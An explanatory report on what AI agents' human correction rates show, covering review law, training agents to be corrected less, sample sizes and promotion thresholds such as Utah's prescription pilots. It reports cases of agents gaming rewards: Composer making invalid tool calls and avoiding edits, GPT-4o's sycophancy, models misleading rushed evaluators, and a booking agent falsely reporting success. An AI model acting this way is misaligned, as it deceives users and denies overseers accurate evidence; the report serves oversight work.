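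Even an override rate of zero doesn't settle whether human review meets the legal test. The ICO asks whether the reviewer has the authority, discretion and competence to change the decision, and gives it meaningful consideration. A reviewer could pass by weighing every case properly, even if they agreed with the tool each time. Overriding 5% of decisions at random should fail, because the reviewer isn't considering the cases.

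The law firm Burges Salmon says that the ICO's draft guidance requires meaningful human involvement in every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks aren't enough. Under that approach, a company can use seeded errors and second readers to test how well its staff review cases, but they must still review each one.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems that the law classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes staying alert to automation bias and being able to override or disregard the system's output. The article doesn't specify how often people should override or disregard it. Near-total agreement with the system isn't a breach by itself, but it could prompt a regulator to ask whether staff can use those powers in practice.

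Too many corrections can also concern regulators. The EDPS says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm has a deficient design, and that institutions shouldn't deploy it until they have dealt with the risks.

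## What happens when an agent is trained or rewarded to be corrected less?

A company whose agent needs frequent correction will want to lower the correction rate, and it can use the corrections to train the agent. In reinforcement learning, software gives each of a model's actions a number called a reward, then adjusts the model so that actions with high rewards become more common. If accepted work gets a positive reward and corrected work gets a negative one, the model learns to produce work that people correct less often.

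An agent trained or rewarded to be corrected less may make fewer mistakes, which is what the company wants. But it can also lower its correction rate by offering less work, offering easier work or making its mistakes harder to notice, so the rate becomes weaker evidence of quality once it is a target. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) applies to the acceptance rate of coding tools. The same problem can arise without training, for example if a team tries 20 sets of instructions for its agent and keeps the one that leads to the fewest corrections.

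### Offering less

Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion. In 2025, the company trained the Tab model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified set of rewards:

| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The programmer accepts a suggestion | 0.75 |
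| The programmer rejects a suggestion | −0.25 |
| The model shows nothing | 0 |

If the programmer has a probability *p* of accepting a suggestion, the average reward for showing it is:

*0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25*

This is above zero only when *p* is more than 25%, so a model that maximizes its reward will show a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is above that threshold, and otherwise show nothing. Rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 would move the threshold to 50%. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

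The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300. The new one would show 790 and programmers would accept about 303 (38.4%), so they would read 30% fewer suggestions that they end up rejecting. That is an improvement if the accepted suggestions are as useful as the old ones, but Jackson and colleagues don't report how long the suggestions were or how much of the accepted code programmers kept.

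Raising the acceptance rate can also deprive users of suggestions they would have accepted. Mozannar and colleagues used records from 535 programmers at Microsoft to test a filter that hides Copilot's least promising suggestions. Of every 1,000 suggestions, programmers had accepted 225. At one setting, the filter would have hidden 529, including about 46 that programmers had accepted. The acceptance rate would have risen from 22.5% to about 38% (179 of 471). (Mozannar and colleagues report 45.6%, which they expect to be an overestimate.) But programmers would have lost about a fifth of the suggestions they had accepted.

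Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how much time the hidden suggestions would have saved. Mozannar and colleagues derive a threshold for this. If we ignore the wait for a suggestion to appear, showing it saves time on average when:

*p > time to check it / (time to write the code by hand − time to edit the suggestion)*

If a short suggestion takes 5 seconds to check and 10 to edit, and would take 30 seconds to write from scratch, showing it saves time on average when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. For a long suggestion that takes 30 seconds to check, 60 to edit and 300 to write, the threshold is 12.5%. A model with a fixed 25% threshold would hide a long suggestion with a 20% chance of acceptance, even though showing it would save 18 seconds on average.

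Hiding suggestions also removes the evidence a team needs to check the filter, because programmers can't accept or reject suggestions they don't see. Mozannar and colleagues recommend a keyboard shortcut that lets programmers see a hidden suggestion. A team could also show a small random sample of the suggestions the filter would hide and count how many of them programmers accept.

### Offering easier things

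GitHub originally tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, but later concluded that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, according to *The road to better completions* (GitHub, 2025).

Short code suggestions have an advantage in acceptance rate because they contain fewer places to go wrong. If each line has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, a one-line suggestion is right 90% of the time and a seven-line suggestion only 48% of the time. A model can raise its acceptance rate by offering the seven lines one at a time, but the programmer then has to stop and check seven suggestions instead of one.

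Mozannar and colleagues tested which lengths of code suggestion score highest with a model that predicts whether programmers will accept a suggestion. They gave the model correct solutions to 164 Python problems and had it score each one cut off at every possible point, from the first word or symbol to the full solution. When the programmer had already written some of the code, the highest-scoring version was the first fifth of the solution or less in over 60 problems, and the first word or symbol alone in at least 40. The model had learned only from Copilot's suggestions, so patterns in those suggestions may partly explain the result.

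GitHub therefore also began tracking accepted-and-retained characters, which measures how much suggested text stays in the code. Its 2025 model raised this figure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. The two gains together are better evidence than a higher acceptance rate alone, because raising acceptance through shorter suggestions would tend to reduce the number of characters kept.

But the training then caused a different problem, as an early version wrote overly long suggestions with too many comments (notes in the code that don't affect what the program does). GitHub calls this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the developers wanted. The company added a penalty for unnecessary comments. It doesn't blame the new metric for them, but counting retained characters would give a harmless comment as much credit as working code of the same length.

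Maintainers merge agents' documentation changes far more often than changes meant to make software faster, so an agent that is rewarded for merges and chooses its own tasks could earn more reward by writing documentation.

### Cursor's Composer

Composer is a model that Cursor built for its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes training it on how people respond to its work, with a new version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the agent's edits persisted 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the agent replied 10.3% faster.

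During this training, Composer also learned two ways to avoid a bad reward without doing better work. One involved tool calls, the instructions an agent issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so those examples never counted against Composer, and it learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose success earns 1 point, failure loses 1, and the model has a 30% chance of success. Trying the task then earns −0.4 points on average, while a discarded example scores 0. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken tool calls as bad outcomes.

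The other flaw was that part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. It learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Asking is sensible when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to keep the editing rate stable. Without that change, the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply.

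A team that watched only the correction rate could have mistaken both tricks for progress, since users can't revert an edit the agent never made. The 2.28% rise in persistence is also hard to interpret without knowing whether the new version's edits were as numerous and as difficult as the old one's.

Cursor argues that training on real users makes such tricks easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users will object if their work isn't done, so Cursor can treat each trick as a bug report and use it to repair the reward.

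This argument is convincing for tricks that users can see. A programmer who asks for a fix and keeps getting questions will soon complain. It is less convincing for a wrong edit that looks right, because the user has no reason to object. Feedback on Composer's edits usually arrives within an hour, and many bugs take longer to appear. Cursor's claim that a higher reward means a better model also depends on the reward reflecting what users want, and in both of these cases it didn't.

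### An update that users liked

An agent can also reduce corrections by being more agreeable or more convincing. OpenAI released an overly agreeable model in April 2025, after a small trial in which users' reactions looked good.

The release was an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

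OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The release process had no test for sycophancy, so OpenAI had to choose between the users' favourable reactions and the testers' doubts. It released the update based on the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

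The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from usage data and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and, starting on Monday, took about 24 hours to restore the old version.

A bigger trial judged on the same ratings might well have led to the same decision, because the ratings measured whether people liked the answers. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when the live comparison looks good.

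Meta found a similar conflict when it trained a chatbot to earn more "Love" reactions, a heart that users can attach to a message. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) compared two strengths of this reward with a version that didn't use it. The weaker one raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7% and the stronger one by 28%. Both lowered the model's helpfulness and safety scores, and the stronger one lowered helpfulness more. Too much of this training also led the model to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

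Users don't necessarily prefer the more accurate assistant. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed one version of a model to put accuracy ahead of agreement. When a simulated user pushed back on its answers to factual questions, it was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the same model without those instructions. But in two studies with about 200 people each, participants rated the more accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying. They were discussing policy opinions or getting feedback on emails, so they weren't rating the factual answers. Versions designed to be extra sycophantic didn't get higher ratings than the ordinary model.

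### Approval of wrong answers

Training for approval could also lower the detection rate by making errors more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve of. The reward usually comes from a separate reward model that imitates human judgements.

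People had three minutes to check an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to check a program, and earned more for correct judgements. They approved many more wrong answers after the training:

| Task | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text, with a reward model built for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a text, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
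| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote, whereas the original model's usually failed the first one. On the reading questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence.

If an agent is wrong 10% of the time, a change like the one in the top row would reduce corrected errors from 5.9% of outputs to 3.5% and raise uncorrected errors from 4.1% to 6.5%.

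Later work casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code had cut the texts so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model didn't see the text at all, so it could reward an answer for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text.

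Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with the full texts and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer found the model earning higher rewards while getting worse at the task. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, although they found that the original setup had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

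Wen and colleagues replied, in another version of the critique titled *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that leaving out the text was deliberate because people with limited time can't check long documents either. The original figures are therefore a poor estimate of what RLHF does when the model and the reward have the necessary information. They are still a warning for a company that rewards an agent for approvals by hurried reviewers who can't see the customer's account, since those reviewers also have to judge an answer mostly by how it sounds.

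An experiment with a booking agent shows how an agent rewarded for fewer corrections could learn to hide its failures when the user can't see what it did. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained the agent on ratings from simulated users. Its booking tool always failed, and users tended to give a bad rating if the agent admitted this. The agent learned to say that the booking had succeeded, which gives the user no reason to correct it, or to talk the user out of the trip.

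In a separate simulation of therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background and behaved normally with everyone else. The average rating or correction rate would barely change as a result. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often didn't detect the manipulative models either. Language models played all the users, and the researchers designed some of those users to be easy to exploit, so the experiments show that this can happen but not how often it does.

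An agent can be sycophantic even if its reward leaves out approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy at each stage of training for three small open models. Most of the sycophancy was present before the models were trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. That stage increased it in only 4 of the 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. These models weren't trained on live ratings from their own users, so we can't infer from this result how much such ratings contributed to OpenAI's problem.

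### Targets for staff and suppliers

Companies can also set targets for the people who are supposed to correct a system. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the US insurer UnitedHealth, uses an algorithm to predict how many days an older patient will need in a nursing home after leaving hospital. NaviHealth's case managers can recommend a longer stay, and a doctor at the company makes the final decision.

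Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, obtained internal documents showing that NaviHealth expected case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the algorithm's predictions in 2022 and within 1% in 2023. The target applied to each manager's patients as a group, so under the 2023 target, ten patients with a predicted total of 100 days could stay for up to 101. A manager who obtained two extra days for one of them would miss the target unless another patient left early.

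Former employees said that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One said she lost her job for missing paperwork deadlines and performance goals, including this target. UnitedHealth denied giving staff incentives to use the algorithm to deny care. It said that medical directors base denials on Medicare's rules, and that the target was one of several performance measures.

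A target like this gives staff a reason to make actual stays match the predictions, so a close match is poor evidence that the predictions are right. Appeal outcomes are more informative. Ross and Herman report that most of private Medicare insurers' denials of skilled nursing care are eventually overturned.

Suppliers can have the same incentive. NaviHealth originally offered to manage patients' care after they left hospital in return for a share of any savings, so it could earn more from shorter stays. A supplier of support agents that is paid only when no person steps in could lower the handoff rate by making it harder to find the option to speak to a person.

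A bonus for a low override rate puts an individual reviewer in a similar position. Suppose the bonus goes to reviewers who override no more than 2% of an agent's decisions. A reviewer who finds five wrong decisions in 100 can earn it only by letting three through. Requiring a minimum override rate would create the opposite problem, because a reviewer who found too few mistakes would have to change correct decisions to meet it.

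## How should correction rates count in a decision to widen or narrow an agent's independence?

Correction rates are better evidence for choosing between two versions of an agent than for letting an agent work with less supervision. Reviewers' habits affect both versions in a comparison, so much of their influence cancels out. Whether to reduce supervision depends on how often the agent is actually wrong and what happens once fewer people are checking.

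### A fair comparison of two versions

In a good canary comparison, the same reviewers judge both versions without knowing which one produced the work. For example, when a customer writes to a support team, the software picks a version at random and shows the worker its draft without a label. Both versions then get a similar mix of requests, and a strict worker affects both correction rates. The label is left off because people may check work more closely if they know it comes from a new version. Workers may still recognise a version by its style, so the team can ask them afterwards to guess which version wrote each draft. If they guess much better than chance, the comparison wasn't blind.

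Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a similar experiment comparing code reviews with and without a label saying that AI wrote the code. Jarmak recommends deciding beforehand how to assign reviewers, whether anyone may see the same work twice, how to balance the order and which defects count, and using the same pieces of work in both conditions. A support team can have both versions of its agent draft a reply to each request, then show the two drafts to different workers. This doesn't work for actions such as paying a refund, because only one version can carry them out.

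### How many decisions the comparison needs

If the current version has a correction rate of 4%, a team needs about 1,860 decisions per version to detect a rise to 6%. This assumes a 5% significance level, which means that the test would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time if the versions were equal. It also assumes 80% power, which means that the test would detect a real difference of this size 80% of the time. The formula is:

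*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two correction rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. Smaller differences need far more decisions:

| Correction rates to tell apart | Decisions per version |
|---|---|
| 18% and 27% | 330 |
| 4% and 6% | 1,860 |
| 4% and 5% | 6,700 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |

The first row uses the rates from the earlier canary example. With only 100 drafts per version, a gap that large would appear about 13% of the time even if the versions were equally good. The last row could describe a rare but serious mistake, such as deleting a customer's account. An afternoon-long canary has almost no chance of showing that such a mistake has become twice as common.

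These figures assume that differences between reviewers cancel out, which they don't if each reviewer sees only one version, for example because the company releases the new version to one office at a time. Suppose each reviewer makes 50 decisions and the within-reviewer correlation is 0.05, meaning that two decisions by the same person are slightly more alike than two by different people. The team must then multiply the sample size by 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05, or 3.45, which raises it from 1,860 to about 6,400 decisions per version. It would need about 257 reviewers across both versions, compared with 75 if each reviewer judged both and responded to the difference in roughly the same way.

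The team should also fix the sample size in advance. If it checks the result every day and stops as soon as the difference looks significant, it will report a false difference much more than 5% of the time.

### What a clean record proves

If reviewers check 300 of an agent's actions and correct none, the team can be 95% confident that the correction rate is below about 1%, provided the actions are independent. This is because an agent with a 1% rate would complete 300 actions without a correction only about 5% of the time.

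The error rate could be much higher than the correction rate. If the reviewers caught only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, an agent that was wrong about 7% of the time would also have a correction rate of 1%. The clean record could therefore include around 20 mistakes that nobody noticed.

Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, criticise the common rule of giving an agent more freedom after ten clean approvals. Ten approvals can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%. That doesn't mean the next action is likely to fail, but it does mean that ten trials can't distinguish a perfect agent from one that fails a quarter of the time. Taneja and Weber instead start from the highest failure rate the company will tolerate, *ε*, and calculate how many clean runs it needs for 95% confidence:

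*N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε)*

This formula treats every clean run as a success. If reviewers catch only a share *d* of errors, we can replace *ε* with *ε × d*:

| Highest tolerable error rate | Clean runs needed if reviewers catch every error | If they catch half | If they catch 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 219 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 440 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 | 1,100 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 1,197 | about 4,400 |

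Even these numbers are minimums, because an agent's actions on the same system tend to succeed or fail together. Taneja and Weber also point out that an approval record shows how the agent performs under review, while the company needs to know how it will perform without review. If reviewers were rejecting the bad actions, the clean run partly reflects their work. Taneja and Weber know of no way to determine unreviewed performance from the approval record alone.

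Their rule also restarts the count whenever a reviewer rejects an action. They calculate that an agent with a 5% failure rate would need 392 approvals on average to reach 59 in a row, and treat this as a drawback of the rule. But such an agent will also eventually be promoted by luck. The 95% confidence applies to 59 runs chosen in advance, so the team loses it if they keep waiting for a clean streak.

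A low failure rate can still produce many failures once the agent works alone. At a failure rate of 0.5%, an agent has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 actions. A company that applies the rule separately to 100 kinds of action could wrongly let the agent work alone on about five of them.

Each kind of action also needs its own record. Jarmak notes that hundreds of clean service restarts don't show whether an agent can safely replace passwords and access keys. The decision also needs revisiting when the model or its instructions change, because the old record describes a different system. Approvals that follow an edit shouldn't count as clean. If a reviewer approves every database query after correcting which customer it covers, the approval rate is 100%, but the agent would get every query wrong on its own.

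Some actions should require human approval however good the agent's record is. Taneja and Weber never let an agent delete a code repository or change access rights unattended, because a good record doesn't make these actions reversible. Jarmak also always requires human approval for actions that are irreversible or could do widespread damage.

### Why a rise counts for more than a fall

A rise in corrections is a better reason to pause a rollout than a fall is for giving the agent more independence, because the team can inspect each correction. If staff correct 60 drafts this week instead of the usual 30, the team can read all 60 and may quickly find the cause, such as an old price that the agent keeps quoting. If corrections fall from 60 to 30, the agent may be making fewer mistakes or staff may be noticing fewer of them, and the team has no list of unnoticed mistakes to check.

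Reviewers also tend to pay less attention as they get used to an agent, so a fall in the correction rate often has an explanation unrelated to quality, while a rise occurs despite that decline in attention. Wrongly widening an agent's independence is also harder to detect than pausing unnecessarily, because it removes the people best placed to notice the extra mistakes it lets through. An unnecessary pause delays the rollout, but people keep reviewing the agent's work and can soon discover that it was fine.

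The main objection is that corrections can also rise for harmless reasons. The agent may reach new users who don't yet know how to instruct it, or people may start giving it harder tasks because it did well on easy ones. A manager may have told staff to check more carefully, in which case the rise is a good sign. If every rise led to tighter limits on the agent, a team that wanted to keep using it would have a reason to stop correcting it.

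A rise in the correction rate doesn't prove that the agent has become worse, but it is reasonable to stop expanding the rollout while someone reads the corrections and compares the same users and types of task before and after the rise. If the rise comes only from people who joined this month, their inexperience is a likely explanation.

An alarm can detect a rise in the correction rate quickly. With 200 decisions a day and a usual correction rate of 4%, a team expects eight corrections a day. If it sets the alarm at 16 corrections, chance alone will trigger it on fewer than one day in 100. If the rate doubles to 8%, the alarm will go off on about half of days.

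*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) applies a similar asymmetry to agents that learn from a professional. Its system automatically withdraws independence if the correction rate exceeds a limit, but only a person can grant more. A fall in quality scores is a reason to roll the agent back only if the agent got worse, so the system distinguishes this from a change in the professional's methods or in the scoring criteria.

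Their promotion rule is less convincing. It requires the correction rate to be below a fixed limit and lower than it was three review periods earlier. They don't propose a value for the limit. An agent could meet both conditions just because its reviewers are losing interest and correcting less. Weber and Taneja recognise this problem and recommend regular checks with seeded errors. An agent that had no corrections three periods ago can't meet the second condition, because its rate can't fall below zero.

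### What remains after approval ends

When an agent no longer asks for approval, people can't edit or reject its actions in advance. The team has to rely on undone actions, interruptions and complaints, which usually reveal fewer errors, and later.

Suppose an agent gets 50 of its 1,000 weekly actions wrong. Under full review, people reject 25 of the 50, so the correction rate is 2.5%. The company then lets the agent act alone, and users notice and undo 5 mistakes a week. The agent is no better and twice as many mistakes now take effect, but the correction rate has fallen to 0.5%, which makes the decision look justified.

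Each of the remaining signals has gaps. Some errors, such as leaking a password, can't be undone, and people can interrupt an agent only if they are watching it. Anthropic reports that Nuro, the robotaxi developer, runs research agents overnight and has people review their finished pull requests by morning. Those reviews can still produce corrections, but few people will be awake to interrupt the agents while they run. Complaints come only from people who notice a problem and think it is worth reporting.

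When an automated check screens an agent's actions, the actions it blocks can also be counted. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of Claude Code sessions include at least one action that auto mode blocked. This shows the check is active, but not how many harmful actions it missed or how many harmless ones it blocked.

### Keeping a random share under review

A team can recover some of the lost evidence by having people review a random sample of the agent's actions. If the agent takes 1,000 actions a week and the software holds 5% for approval, people review 50 a week, or 650 in 13 weeks. Suppose they correct 13 of the 650 (2%), and a test with seeded errors shows that they catch half of all mistakes. If they never correct acceptable work, the agent's error rate is about 4%, with a range of roughly 2% to 7% from chance alone.

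The software should choose which actions to send for review, and only after the agent has decided what to do. If the agent chooses, the sample will show how it does when it is unsure, but not how often it is confidently wrong. Reviewers who see 50 cases a week instead of 1,000 also have more time to open the customer's account or run the code.

Reviewing a small sample of actions can't protect against rare, serious harm. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a week and one of them is seriously harmful, a 5% sample will include about one harmful action every 20 weeks, and the other 19 will go ahead. A team should keep requiring approval for every action that could do that kind of damage.

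### Linking corrections to later outcomes

Early corrections are more informative if the team can see what happened afterwards. Jarmak recommends recording, for each action, what the agent proposed, how much freedom it had, what the reviewer decided or changed, and whether anyone later reversed the action or reported an incident. The team also has to define success for each type of action, because a restart command can finish without an error even if the service never comes back.

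For example, reviewers approve 900 of 1,000 actions unchanged in January, and people later reverse 18 of those (2%). In March, reviewers approve 960 unchanged, and people reverse 48 (5%) over an equally long period. The increase in reversals suggests that reviewers let more mistakes through, although the approval rate alone would suggest that the agent improved. Jarmak considers rising approvals combined with rising reversals an argument against promotion.

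The same record can show whether early corrections are worth watching. If the request types that staff correct most also lead to the most reversals and complaints, a canary that measures corrections can give a useful early warning. If most complaints come from request types that staff rarely correct, reviewers are probably missing errors there.

### Asking only about consequential actions

Several developers want agents to ask people about fewer actions. In its response to a US government consultation, Microsoft argued that agents should send only higher-impact or uncertain actions to human reviewers. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch it work on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks.

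The case for this approach is that people have limited attention and should spend it where a mistake would matter. Its success depends on who decides which actions are consequential. In Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, some participants wrote their own permission rules in advance. In an analysis of the first 94 participants, this group blocked 25 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than people who judged every action. The group that had an AI model decide some actions blocked about 6 points less. Only 16 of the 94 people wrote their own rules, so the 25-point gap could be anywhere from 10 to 40 points. Still, it suggests that people can allow too much when they have to decide before seeing the particular action.

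Overall reliability also depends on the quality of the remaining human review. Suppose an agent handles 60% of cases and gets 88% of them right, and people handle the rest. If people are right 95% of the time, the overall success rate is 90.8%. If they are right 85% of the time, it is 86.8%, and a company with a 90% target would miss it even though the agent hasn't changed. *READY or Not* (2026) finds that in this kind of deployment, which reliability targets can be met depends more on the assumed quality of human review than on the agent's ability. Assuming better reviewers can also lead a company to let the agent handle more cases, including ones where it is less reliable.

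### Anthropic's decision to prompt less

Anthropic also relied partly on a low correction rate when it decided to stop asking most Claude Code users for approval, but it treated the rate as evidence that the reviewers were unreliable. The experiment with planted dangerous commands is a much better basis for the decision, because it measured how many of the commands the testers and auto mode each stopped.

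Anthropic also commissioned tests from outside companies. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve auto mode, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack Claude Code with instructions hidden in material the agent read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, that result would imply a success rate below about 0.4%. But Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and if repeats of a scenario tend to give the same result, the upper limit is closer to 4%.

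Anthropic rolled out auto mode gradually. Its staff used it by default, and customers could choose it before it became the default on most plans on 14 August 2026. Large business customers still had to opt in at that point. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

Anthropic also kept ways to narrow the agent's freedom. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and Claude can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to systems customers depend on.

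The evidence supports replacing reflexive approval with auto mode, but it doesn't show that auto mode is safe enough for every use. A company whose reviewers catch most dangerous commands could lose protection by switching.

### Published promotion thresholds

Little evidence supports most published thresholds. One proposal is to promote an agent when people approve about 95% of its actions unchanged. Jarmak traces this proposal to a practitioner's article that reports no measurement supporting the number. Jarmak suggests that a team instead decide what increase in failures would make promotion unacceptable, and then collect enough cases to detect it. If failures are too rare for that, the agent's own record can't justify promoting it.

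Utah has set agreement thresholds for an agent that renews psychiatric prescriptions. Legion, the company behind it, has a temporary exemption that the state grants to companies whose AI products don't fit its current laws. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a doctor must review each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and the rate of agreement with the agent must be above 98%. Doctors review the next 1,000 after the prescription has gone to the pharmacy, and the rate must be above 99%. The company then moves to reviewing a random sample each month.

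The department doesn't explain why it chose 98% and 99%. An agent can pass the first stage with four disagreements in 250, but its true disagreement rate could then be as high as about 3.6%. With nine disagreements in 1,000, the true rate could be as high as about 1.6%.

In an earlier Utah pilot, the agreement rate depended on how agreement was defined. Doctronic's agent renews prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the agent recommended. When a doctor asked for more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

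Neither figure would meet Legion's 98% threshold. The 97% is also biased upwards, because the second doctor saw only renewals that the first had questioned, so the extra review could only turn disagreements into agreements. Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the renewals, and the state has since started an independent review.

Some of the disagreement may reflect differences between doctors. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy therefore expects companies to compare disagreement between the AI and human reviewers with a measured rate of disagreement between people, and to publish the results that led to each change of phase. The severity of disagreements matters too. In an early update, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that Doctronic had rated each disagreement for medical risk, and that none was worse than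 "minor-to-moderate".

For the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) also requires Doctronic to report complaints and any harm to patients' health that it learns of, along with agreement rates and a random sample of cases.

Doctors thought Doctronic's agent was too cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew, and the company says it can adjust the agent to approve more. That may be sensible, but the adjusted agent would approve cases that the old one sent to a doctor, so the old agent's agreement rate wouldn't show how well the new one handles them.

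Doctronic was still in the first phase after seven months. For the next phase, Healthesystems, a pharmacy-benefits company, describes a contract under which doctors review every decision for the next 1,000 patients after the fact, but Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will sample 10% of cases. If doctors found no mistakes, 1,000 reviews would put the rate of mistakes they can detect below about 0.3%, while 100 reviews (10% of 1,000) would only put it below about 3%.

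Utah is meanwhile expanding the programme. In October 2026 the state approved three more pilots, which could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).
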